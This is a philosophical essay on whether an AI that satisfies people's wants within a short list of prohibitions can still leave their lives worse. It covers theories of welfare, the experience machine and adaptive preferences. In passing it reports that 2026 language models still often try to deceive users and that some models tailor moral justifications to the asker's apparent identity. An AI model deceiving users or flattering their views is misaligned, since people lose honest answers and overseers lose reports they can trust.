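# Satisfied wants and worse lives: can the outcome be condemned without judging people's wants?

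## Wants, welfare and the idea of a short list of prohibitions

In philosophy, a person's well-being is whatever is good in itself for her, as distinct from what is useful to her or what others admire in her. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to getting what one wants. People are usually better off when they get things they want, such as health, company and work they can do well. But a person can get everything she asks for, say that she is content, and still seem to have lost much of what made her life good. Moral philosophers have argued over such cases for decades. These cases now also matter in practice to researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, because companies build many AI systems to give people what they ask for, click on or approve of, and a system that did this very well could damage lives without anyone complaining.

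One proposal for keeping such systems safe is to have them serve people's wishes without doing anything on a short list of things almost everyone forbids, such as killing, injuring, coercing and lying. This requires little moral knowledge. Whether these limits are enough depends on what a want is, what makes a life go well, and how much loss can occur without breaking any of the prohibitions.

### Wants and three theories of welfare

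A want, or preference, is what a person desires or would choose. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes a more exact definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: a person desires something if she is inclined to do whatever would make it likely to happen, supposing that her beliefs are true. This definition doesn't mention pleasure, so someone who opens an app forty times a day wants to open it, even if she enjoys it very little and says she would rather stop. She also has a conflicting want to stop, but a system that learns only from her behaviour will detect only the want to open the app.

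Most philosophers still divide theories of what makes a life go well into the three kinds that Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984. Roger Crisp describes these and the standard objections to them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. The view is attractive because it is odd to tell someone that a thing she doesn't enjoy is doing her good. But Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by intensity and duration. Adding them up this way implies that a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures and a long enough life would be better off than a human being with eighty full years, which some hedonists accept.

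Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists took to the view because they could observe choices, while pleasure is hard to measure. Parfit challenges the simple version with the example of a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for it every morning and makes going without it painful. Each dose satisfies a desire, so the simple version implies that the addict's life improves daily. Defenders answered by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. Another difficult case is a young monk who entered the monastery as a child and prefers to stay, but has no conception of life outside it as a cook or a gardener. Defenders responded by appealing to the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Both revisions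 make welfare depend less on what the person wants today, which is what an AI system can most easily observe.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Critics call this élitist. Theorists can reply by putting autonomy on the list, or by adopting a hybrid view on which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. They can also answer, as Crisp observes, that a theory might be both élitist and true.

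The three camps disagree about an example that John Rawls made famous. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all else to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and she does. An informed-desire theorist has to say that this life is best for her. A hedonist needs to know how much she enjoys the counting before answering. An objective-list theorist thinks she is missing most of what is worth having, however content she is. Crisp calls the case philosophical "bedrock", and it is hard to see what further fact about the mathematician would lead the camps to agree.

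### The thin-prohibition approach

Anyone who wanted to build an AI on one of these theories would first have to win that argument. The thin-prohibition approach avoids it. Its supporters hold that if an AI respects a short list of prohibitions found in almost every moral tradition, it can safely serve people's wishes without knowing what else they value. For example, it could give a grass-counter the better counting tool she asks for without anyone having to decide whether she is wasting her life.

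The political appeal may be greater than the technical one. A few companies build the most capable systems and people all over the world use them, so engineers who built in a richer account of the good would be imposing some people's account on users who may not share it. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, treats this danger as central. In a summary on the company's site, Gabriel (2020) suggests looking for principles on which people's moral beliefs already overlap. He finds human rights promising because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them.

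Gabriel does not think a minimum is enough, though. In the full paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he separates minimalist value alignment, which means tying an AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which means getting it to follow the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the whole world. Minimalism in this sense involves a little more than a list of bans, since a scheme of value has some positive content. Even so, Gabriel warns that systems that meet it could be "safe and reliable but still a long way from what is best".

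Gabriel sees three problems with wants as a target. People sometimes want things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or a wish to hurt themselves. They sometimes want to restrict or hurt other people. And they sometimes ask for less because misfortune has taught them to expect less. A list of prohibitions deals fairly well with wants aimed at other people, but does almost nothing about self-harming or adapted ones. Gabriel therefore proposes a further rough limit, that an AI should not act against people's interests, and he thinks disagreement about the core of those interests (health, security, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships, a sense of self-worth) is relatively narrow. If he is right, neutrality is a weaker reason for keeping to a short list of prohibitions than it first appears.

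The most exact statement of the thin view is David Dalrymple's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", where "deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions. Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and directs a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British public research agency, proposed it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The hypothesis concerns the possible futures predicted by a model of the world. It is that these futures have a set of features, clear enough for people to understand, and that keeping every feature near zero makes it very likely that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. A further part of the hypothesis is that keeping them at zero is feasible with technology within science's reach. Dalrymple hoped to find the features in a formal notion of boundaries between agents.

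*Safety First*, a post that collects his statements on the idea and that he endorsed in a comment, includes his analogy with protecting someone's hearing. Keeping the sound below 80 decibels protects it, even if you understand nothing about music. The analogy is good, but it also shows how little the hypothesis guarantees, because someone whose hearing is safe may still spend the evening listening to dreadful music.

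Dalrymple acknowledged that his constraints would probably not keep people from dying of cancer, which happens inside a person's own boundary, though they would prevent deaths from violence or pandemics. He meant the arrangement to buy time for the harder problem of giving people what they would want on reflection, and the same post quotes a warning, from an explanation of his plan, against relying on such a partial solution for decades. In a comment on his original proposal, he also asked for "some baseline minimum of good things", for instance enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living, which goes beyond a prohibition. Citing the hypothesis to show that an AI needs no view of what is good for people stretches a temporary safeguard against catastrophe into a permanent arrangement that also covers ordinary losses.

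*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also casts doubt on the list's foundations. It argues that a morality that could please everyone must be thin, "if it exists at all", and that people do not build their ethics on top of one. Each person holds the detailed morality of a whole culture, and a breach of its local rules feels as serious as a breach of the rules philosophers call universal. This suggests that an AI which kept only to the common core would often strike people as having wronged them, though it does not show that bans on killing or lying vary much from place to place.

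### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known argument against short lists is older than all of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007. In it, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump makes whatever its user specifies come true by any physically possible route. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. He cannot type "rescue her", so he specifies that her distance from the centre of the building should grow. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can.

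Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argues that all the judgments a person would make about possible outcomes have some finite description, but that this description need not be short. A list of exceptions leaves gaps, and a powerful enough optimiser will exploit them in ways a human rescuer would never have considered.

The story is a weaker objection to the thin approach than it seems. Death and injury are on the short list, so a device that respected the list would neither blow up the building nor drop the mother from the window. The essay later gives a better example, in which a wormhole swallows her and sets her down on a desert island. Yudkowsky ranks this above her death and below a life in which she is well and in contact with the people she knows. Nobody has killed her, injured her or lied to her, and it is debatable whether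 a rescue counts as coercion, yet she has lost nearly everyone. The two writers also mean different things by "safe". Dalrymple wants to exclude catastrophe, while Yudkowsky wants the outcome the wisher had in mind, free of side effects that would have made him reject the plan, so they could both be right.

Many designers would choose the Regret Button's rule of avoiding whatever the user comes to regret. In the story, the rule fails because the user dies before he comes to regret anything. It would fail just as completely if the user changed until he had no regrets.

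### What language models have changed

The essay concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly how much information it takes to specify them. That complexity bears on what builders would have to get an AI to want. Some readers instead took the essay as a prediction that machines would never understand human values, which language models then appeared to refute. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note added in May 2024, since the essay made no claim about what an AI could predict or understand.

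Matthew Barnett had argued the year before, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this defence skips a step. He accepts that understanding values and caring about them are different, but he places the job of specifying values between the two. That job is to produce something people can use in practice to judge how good an outcome is. MIRI's researchers had described it as hard, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to doing it about as well as an average person. If so, developers could consult a model instead of trying to write human morality down.

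A commenter on *Safety First* argued that builders with enough control over an AI to stop it killing everyone could presumably also tell it not to do anything its language model thinks people would dislike, at least without checking first. On this view, a short list is useful only to someone who must put the rules into a mathematical framework that can hold very few. This is a strong argument against the claim that thick moral knowledge is unavailable, but it gives less assurance of safety, because people can also say what they want, and maximising what they say is not always safe.

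Dalrymple, the leading advocate of getting by with little ethics, has changed his view considerably and now rests much of his hope on systems that have absorbed a great deal of it. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models went from merely mirroring human values to understanding what it means to be good, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. His opponent, Gabriel Alfour, replies that neither humans nor models have found any such concept, and that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. Dalrymple grants that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), a conversation with Vals, he still speaks of a risk of 5 to 8 per cent, which he considers unacceptable.

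Measurements support a more modest claim than his. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), most models closely tracked the majority verdict of human annotators, and several exceeded 0.90 agreement on commonsense morality, though scores on questions of justice were lower. Models matched people less well on the reasons for their verdicts. The study scored the overlap between the moral principles that any two judges cited, from 0 for none in common to 1 for identical sets. On commonsense principles, two humans averaged 0.42, a human and a model 0.35, and two frontier models 0.69. The gap between people and models is not large, given how little people agree with each other, but the models are oddly alike. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), a study of whistleblowing, found a similar split between verdicts and reasoning. Models broadly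 reproduced people's judgments but interpreted the whistleblower's disclosure as kinder and less hostile than people did.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models tend to fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This is the most worrying result for a question about satisfied wants. A model that does this would be a poor judge of whether it had changed someone for the worse, because it would reason from the outlook that person has after the change.

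### Four versions of one life

A hypothetical case can test the proposals. Ruth is a bookkeeper who plays the viola in an amateur quartet on Thursdays, is close to her brother, and has been saving for a year-long course in instrument-making. Her life can go on in four ways, and nobody injures her, forces her or lies to her in any of them.

*Regretted use.* Ruth watches a video service for three hours most evenings. She would like to watch for only half an hour, and says so. The service makes no false claims, and she can close it whenever she likes. She misses so many rehearsals that her quartet replaces her with another viola player.

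*Chosen illusion.* A company offers Ruth a simulated life in a celebrated quartet, with simulated colleagues and audiences. It describes the product accurately, including that once inside she will forget that it is simulated. She thinks about it for a month and accepts. She knew about the forgetting when she agreed, though somebody might still call it a deception.

*Shrunken aims.* The other players move away, the instrument-making school closes and Ruth's brother emigrates. She minds at first, but after some years she no longer wants any of it. She still asks her AI assistant for recipes, television and a quiet house, and it promptly supplies them. She says she is satisfied.

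Ruth signs up for an AI companion after reading an honest notice that it will adapt to her and that her tastes may shift as she uses it. None of its suggestions is remarkable on its own. Three years later, she prefers its company to other people's and finds the viola tedious. On reflection she is glad about the change, though it would have dismayed her when she signed up.

The short list prohibits none of the four versions. A Regret Button would catch only regretted use. The theories of welfare do somewhat better, but unevenly. A desire theorist can object to regretted use because it frustrates a want Ruth has about how her life goes as a whole. The same theorist has much less to say against changed wants, since Ruth gets what she now wants and approves of wanting it. A hedonist may well rate the chosen illusion as the best of the four. An objective-list theorist can find something wrong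 with every version, but only by telling a contented woman that she is mistaken about her own life.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who argue about cases like Ruth's often fail to distinguish three claims: that the outcome is bad for her, that an AI should not bring it about, and that someone may stop her. Crisp points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A person can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and also a strict liberal view that forbids all paternalism (overriding or steering people's choices for their own good). On some interpretations, he says, John Stuart Mill comes close to that position. So someone can think Ruth's simulated life is a terrible mistake and still insist that nobody may stop her from choosing it.

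Whether Ruth is worse off is a separate question from whether anyone may interfere, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. People who fear interference are tempted to deny that anything bad has happened to her, as though admitting it would give somebody the right to interfere. People who are sure that something bad has happened are tempted to assume they have that right. The companion service may also have done wrong in reshaping Ruth's wants even if her new life is no worse than the old one. The short list is only a proposal about what an AI may do, so Ruth may be worse off even if the AI has broken none of its rules.

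How much the AI's restraint interferes with Ruth depends on the case. A video service that stopped at the half-hour limit she had set would be doing what she asked. A company that refused to sell her the simulation would be denying her something she had knowingly chosen, and if it refused for her own good, that would be hard to distinguish from paternalism.

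## The experience machine and pleasant lives cut off from reality

Ruth's simulated quartet is based on a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. For about thirty-five years most philosophers believed it refuted hedonism, and textbooks presented it that way. Then researchers began trying versions of it on students and paid volunteers, whose answers depended heavily on the wording.

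### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She picks two years' worth of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years'. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after the others. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

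Nozick gives three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. And the machine limits its users to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

Nozick then imagines other machines that might supply what the experience machine lacks. If the trouble is that the person in the tank has no character, a transformation machine could first turn her into whatever sort of person she would like to be, so long as she remains herself. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so character can't be all that was missing. If the trouble is that she makes no difference to the world, a result machine could produce in the world any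 result she would have produced. Nozick doesn't pursue the details, but he finds all these machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

The result machine is the oddest of the three, because it involves no illusion. The novel exists and real people read it. If something is still wrong, it must be that the supposed author did too little of the writing.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the experience machine and made the choice to plug in permanent. He also described a man who is happy only because he doesn't know that his critics snigger at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want that life for a son or daughter. But the man's family lies to him, and lying is already on the short list of prohibitions. The machine is a better test of whether that list is long enough, because it can be sold without lying to the buyer.

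### The argument against hedonism

Lorenzo Buscicchi reviews the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* and separates two ways of reading the argument. On the simpler reading, most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people. That doesn't follow. Most people value wealth, and someone who doesn't care for it is not making a mistake. Buscicchi prefers to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation. With the survey steps that Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, pick out, it goes like this:

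1. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure than life outside, so hedonism implies that it would be better for the person who plugs in.
2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, would still rather live in reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering in that way to so many people is that it is good for them.

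So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Ben Bramble attacks step 1, saying that artificial intelligence is too clumsy with language and facial expression to supply the full pleasures of love and friendship. That was true when he wrote it in 2016, but Nozick had stipulated a machine that can supply them. Bramble also suspects that a machine which erases the memory of plugging in might replace the user with a different consciousness, in which case she gets no benefit. Christopher Belshaw makes the related point that an ordinary person who suddenly found herself rivalling Proust would think it strange, unless the machine had altered much more of her mind than one memory. Buscicchi answers that the thought experiment implicitly guarantees the user's survival. That seems right as a defence of Nozick's argument, but a real machine would not come with that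 guarantee.

The experiments test steps 2 and 3. Hedonists mostly aim at step 4.

### What people choose

Nozick assumed that people would refuse to plug into the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested this by giving questionnaires to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

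Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked American undergraduates to imagine an official telling them that they had been in a machine all along by mistake: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (quoted in *a response to experience machine*, 2022). They could return to their real lives or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives chose to go back, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

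De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He argued that people refuse Nozick's machine because they don't want to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), where he adds risk aversion as another influence and points to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

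The data support the conclusion only weakly. De Brigard had 24 students in each group, so his 54 per cent amounts to 13 people. The 13 per cent that Buscicchi gives for the reversed choice comes from the prison version, and a person can value reality a good deal without being willing to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is more striking, since half of that group turned down a life that was both real and rich. But if attachment to the familiar explained everything, about as many people should stay in the machine as refuse to enter it. Roughly half of De Brigard's students stayed when they heard nothing about the alternative, while 84 per cent of Weijers's students refused to enter. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people care about both familiarity and reality.

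Weijers objected that De Brigard had only replaced a bias towards reality with one towards the machine, because the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's versions. He wrote a scenario meant to favour neither option. In it, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Respondents had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine always works. This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

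The share favouring the machine was about 40 points higher than in Nozick's version. In later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) uses intermediate versions of the scenario to break down this rise. Removing irrelevant worries accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving Boris a half-and-half past for another 12. The half-and-half past, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, therefore explains less than a third of the rise.

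Disbelief in the story explains more of the refusals. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story rules out, for instance that the machine might malfunction. Weijers thought that another tenth had been misled by their imaginations, though some of these had only called the machine unnatural, which, as Buscicchi points out, is close to one of Nozick's own reasons. Even if all of these answers are excluded and every vote for the machine is kept, the students preferred reality by nearly three to one. So biases weaken the evidence for step 2, but they don't overturn it on Nozick's wording.

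Philosophers are no better than lay people at accepting the experience machine scenario as described. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Löhr found that 46 per cent of philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the scenario, compared with 39 per cent of lay people. Löhr also notes in the abstract that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

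### Company, pills and equal happiness

People may also refuse the machine because they don't want to leave particular people. Basil Smith suggested this in 2011, and Weijers tested it with Americans recruited online. The first version of the scenario offered respondents a permanent place in a machine that would be vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness. They would meet no real people there, only enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42 per cent said they should accept. The second version added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so respondents would have no contact with them whether or not they accepted. Of 101 respondents, 68 per cent said they should accept.

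Weijers thinks these numbers weaken the experience machine objection to hedonism. The first figure supports him, since 42 per cent is far from the near-universal refusal that Nozick assumed. The 26-point jump is less favourable to hedonism. Both versions promised more enjoyable company inside the machine than outside it, and the main change was that staying out no longer let people keep their actual friends. Many people apparently want those friends and would not trade them for more enjoyable copies. Some may also have been thinking of their duty to the people left behind, although they were told not to.

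Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked whether the machinery itself puts people off. In their 2018 study, 29 per cent accepted the machine in a short version of Nozick's scenario, 53 per cent accepted a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent accepted a pill that improved their overall functioning. Some of the reluctance to use Nozick's machine is evidently a reaction to the wires and tanks. But the experience pill also leaves its user in the real world, seeing what is there and feeling better about it than the facts warrant, so Buscicchi doubts that it tests the same thing. The popularity of the functioning pill suggests that most people don't mind an artificial aid if it helps them to live their actual lives.

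All of these questions set more pleasure against more reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that we therefore can't use the answers to distinguish hedonists from people who think reality is good but outweighed by a lot of extra pleasure. Rowland rewrote the Boris case so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Most of the other eight had ticked the wrong box, or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

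Participants had no box for "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would have ticked. Buscicchi thinks this severely undermines the study. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter. A more serious worry is what critics call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and one is also real, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose the real one, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure counts would choose it. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows that hardly anyone is certain that reality is worthless, but not how much pleasure people would give up for it.

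The lowest support for pleasure comes from Inglis (2021), who asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this a good future to aim for. Because the question was about everyone's future, the answers probably reflected the students' moral views as much as their ideas about what is good for a single person.

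Surveys like these can show whether most people refuse the machine and which changes in wording lead them to answer differently, but the majority could still be wrong about what makes a life go well.

### The hedonists' replies

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, finds an ambiguity in Nozick's question whether anything "matters" to us besides how life feels from the inside. Something can matter to a person in the sense that she cares about it, or in the sense that it makes her life better. The experience machine shows that people care about reality, but the argument wrongly treats this as showing that reality is good for them. To separate the two senses, Silverstein imagines a cigarette, similar to Parfit's pleasureless drug, that nearly everyone craves for its own sake. These people care enormously about smoking and refuse to be cured of the craving, even though smoking does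 them no good.

People care about many things besides their own welfare. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*, compares the machine with an offer of a happier, more productive and entirely real life, on condition that you never see your home, family or friends again. Most people would refuse that too, so a refusal needn't express a view about contact with reality. Silverstein adds that a life in a tank may strike us as ugly or unworthy of a human being, and that we easily mistake such judgments for judgments about how well the life is going for the person in it. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him. Silverstein replies that nobody can sort out his own reactions with that much confidence.

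Silverstein also tries to explain where the desire for reality comes from. On his account, people come to want whatever has made them happy in the past, and after a while they want it for itself. Being deceived usually ends in misery, so they learn to want the truth. As Henry Sidgwick observed in the nineteenth century, people who aim only at their own happiness also tend to miss it, so experience teaches them to aim at other things. The machine is a rare case in which aiming straight at happiness would work, so instincts formed in ordinary life mislead us about it. Buscicchi objects that this account requires people to be motivated only by pleasure, but it doesn't. Silverstein says that people really do want other things, and claims only that happiness had a large part in forming those wants.

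This is a fairly good reason to distrust reactions to the machine. Silverstein also suggests, much less convincingly, that hedonism best explains why all our wants lead back to happiness. A want that began with pleasure may be worth satisfying for other reasons too. Natural selection also shaped what people want, but nobody concludes that having descendants is the only thing that is good for them.

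Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, tries to make the question less open to these doubts by asking readers to compare two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, loves and shows courage. In the other, she has the same experiences in a machine. Hedonists have to rate the two lives as equally good for her, but most people don't. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply on the hedonists' behalf that the first life does more for the world, and that we confuse its being morally better with its being better for the person who lives it.

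Eden Lin argues in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016) that philosophers should have used the case to make this comparison. Nobody in it has to leave a familiar life, so status quo bias doesn't arise. The argument needs only the judgment that the real life is even slightly better for the person, not a claim about what people would or should choose. The freebie problem is less serious for Lin's argument than for Rowland's survey, because it concerns what a cautious chooser would pick, whereas Lin asks which life is better. But a reader drawn to the real life may find it hard to tell whether she thinks it is better or is just being cautious, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply also applies to Lin's version.

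### A pill for scientific discovery

Yudkowsky describes a more modest version of the problem in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky told him he wouldn't take one. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them, and each was surprised by the other's response.

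For full value, Yudkowsky wants both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He doesn't think discoveries are valuable whether or not anyone enjoys them, and he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room that no one ever entered. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and he thinks this becomes an important ethical issue once agents are powerful enough to improve people's futures without their knowledge.

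One reader doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for the accomplishment and not find it. That may be right about pills, but it is the same resistance to the story that Weijers found among his students. A hedonist can give a better answer, which is that Yudkowsky is describing what he values and where he would like to steer the future. Silverstein can accept all of this and still deny that the pill would make Yudkowsky's own life go worse.

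That reply makes little practical difference to an assistant that serves people's wishes. Yudkowsky wants to make discoveries, so an assistant that secretly gave him the pill would fail him by his own standards, whichever theory of welfare is true. Stock's case is harder, because he seemed to regard the pill as more fun.

### Wanting the real thing, and wanting the machine

The desire-satisfaction theory easily accounts for someone like Yudkowsky. A person who wants friends and gets simulated ones has not got what she wanted, even if she is content, just as a collector who wants a Vermeer and unknowingly buys a forgery has not got one. We can say that things have gone badly for her without judging her wants from outside, because we only need to notice what she wanted. An AI could apply the same principle if it could distinguish wanting a thing from wanting the feeling of having it. Satisfaction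 scores wouldn't help it do so, because the forgery pleases its owner as much as the original would.

Nozick anticipated this explanation and in 1989 refused to rely on it, because it would make getting what one wants the basic standard. He wrote that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it". In his view, people want contact with reality because it is valuable, and a person who didn't want it would still be missing something.

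The two explanations give different results when someone wants to plug in and understands what that involves, as Ruth does in the chosen illusion. On the standard desire theory, such a person is better off in the machine. Judging by Weijers's 42 per cent, her wish would not be unusual.

A desire theorist might look at what Ruth wants once she is in the machine. By then she has forgotten that the quartet is simulated. She wants her colleagues to respect her playing and the audience to be moved, but neither exists, so these wants go unsatisfied every evening without her finding out. Judged by what she wants at the time, her life is going badly. But she agreed to all this in advance, when she knew the quartet would be simulated, and her decision seems to express the kind of desire about her life as a whole that defenders of the theory put first. If that desire takes priority, the machine is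 good for her. If it doesn't, the theorist has to explain why it should count for less than wants that rest on a mistake.

Now suppose that Ruth never forgets the quartet is simulated, and enjoys it as people enjoy a film or a game. She no longer wants respect from colleagues who don't exist. She wants a certain experience, and she has it all day for the rest of her life. If she has lost all interest in her brother and the viola, her wants are all satisfied. Desire theorists then have no objection, and hedonists never had one. We can still say that she has lost something only if we agree with Nozick that contact with reality is good for a person whether or not she wants it. Even Nozick objected only to spending a whole life this way, and thought that the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses".

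## Wants that shrink to fit circumstances

People can lose interest in a brother or a viola even when no machine is involved. An option closes or becomes too hard to pursue, and for a while the person still wants it and is unhappy. Then the want fades, and she is satisfied again, although she has regained nothing, because she now wants less. Philosophers call a want that someone formed or dropped in this way an adaptive preference. Gabriel had such wants in mind when he warned that some people learn from misfortune to ask for less, and Ruth seems to have several in the shrunken-aims version of her life.

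### The fox and the grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the idea its modern form in an essay, *Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), and a book, *Sour Grapes* (1983). The titles refer to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and says they are sour. Elster criticizes utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. These utilitarians see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox doesn't want them because he is convinced that he can't have them, and Elster thinks this makes it hard to justify the arrangement by pointing to the fox's wants.

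According to Elster, it is very hard to live with wanting many things one can't possibly get. The mind relieves this tension by changing what the person wants, without the person deciding to change. He says this happens "behind my back", through something more like a drive than a desire.

Elster distinguishes this process from several similar ones. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like. If so, moving him back won't undo the change, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the circumstances do. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, so their want came before the restriction and caused it. Rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can produce this contentment on purpose. The subjects adapt because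 they find frustration intolerable. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what he wants. La Fontaine's fox is therefore an awkward example of Elster's idea, because he wrongly thinks the grapes are too green and may like ripe ones as much as ever.

Elster has most trouble with what he calls character planning, in which someone sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. Stoics and Buddhists recommended this, and Elster broadly approves of it. She ends up in what may look like the same state as the fox, contented and wanting nothing out of reach.

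### Telling adaptation from planning

Elster suggests some signs that distinguish people who deliberately plan their wants from people whose wants adapt to their circumstances. Planners usually learn to think better of what they have, while people who adapt think worse of what they can't have. In a less than perfect marriage, a planner might learn to value his wife's good points, while a man who adapts might dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so that people give up more than their circumstances require.

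Elster's most exact test compares a person's rankings before and after her options change. He proposes, "quite tentatively", that if her wants are autonomous and she strictly prefers *x* to *y* with one set of options, a different set should never lead her to strictly prefer *y* to *x*. She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start ranking things she used to be indifferent between. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries should still do so after he gives up on grapes. Elster's example of a reversal is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last.

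Another test is whether someone is free to do what she wants and knows that she is also free not to do it. If so, necessity can't have produced the want.

These tests give conflicting results for Ruth. Suppose that after the quartet broke up she could still have phoned her brother abroad, found a duet partner and taken a weekend class two towns away, but did none of these. That looks like overshooting. She also fails the ranking test, because she used to prefer a long call with her brother to an evening of television and now prefers the television. But she passes the freedom test, because she wants a quiet evening in, can have one, and can go out instead. She can't rehearse with her old quartet, but whether that makes her unfree to do otherwise depends on how finely we describe her alternatives. Elster concedes that the freedom test doesn't apply directly to welfare, because people always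 have the option of not consuming something.

The ranking test has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show why a ranking reversed. Ruth may have stopped liking the phone calls because her brother had become boring. A reversal shows adaptation only if the loss of options caused it, and we were using the test to find out whether it did.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, rejects three accounts he finds in Elster's book of how adaptation differs from character planning. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so are most of the processes that make people want food or sleep, and nobody thinks these wants compromise anyone's autonomy. The third is that drives shape adapted wants, while wants about one's own wants shape planned ones. Colburn answers with an example from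 the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to be obedient wants not to wash the dishes, and also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If the second want quietly suppresses the first, she hardly seems more autonomous than before.

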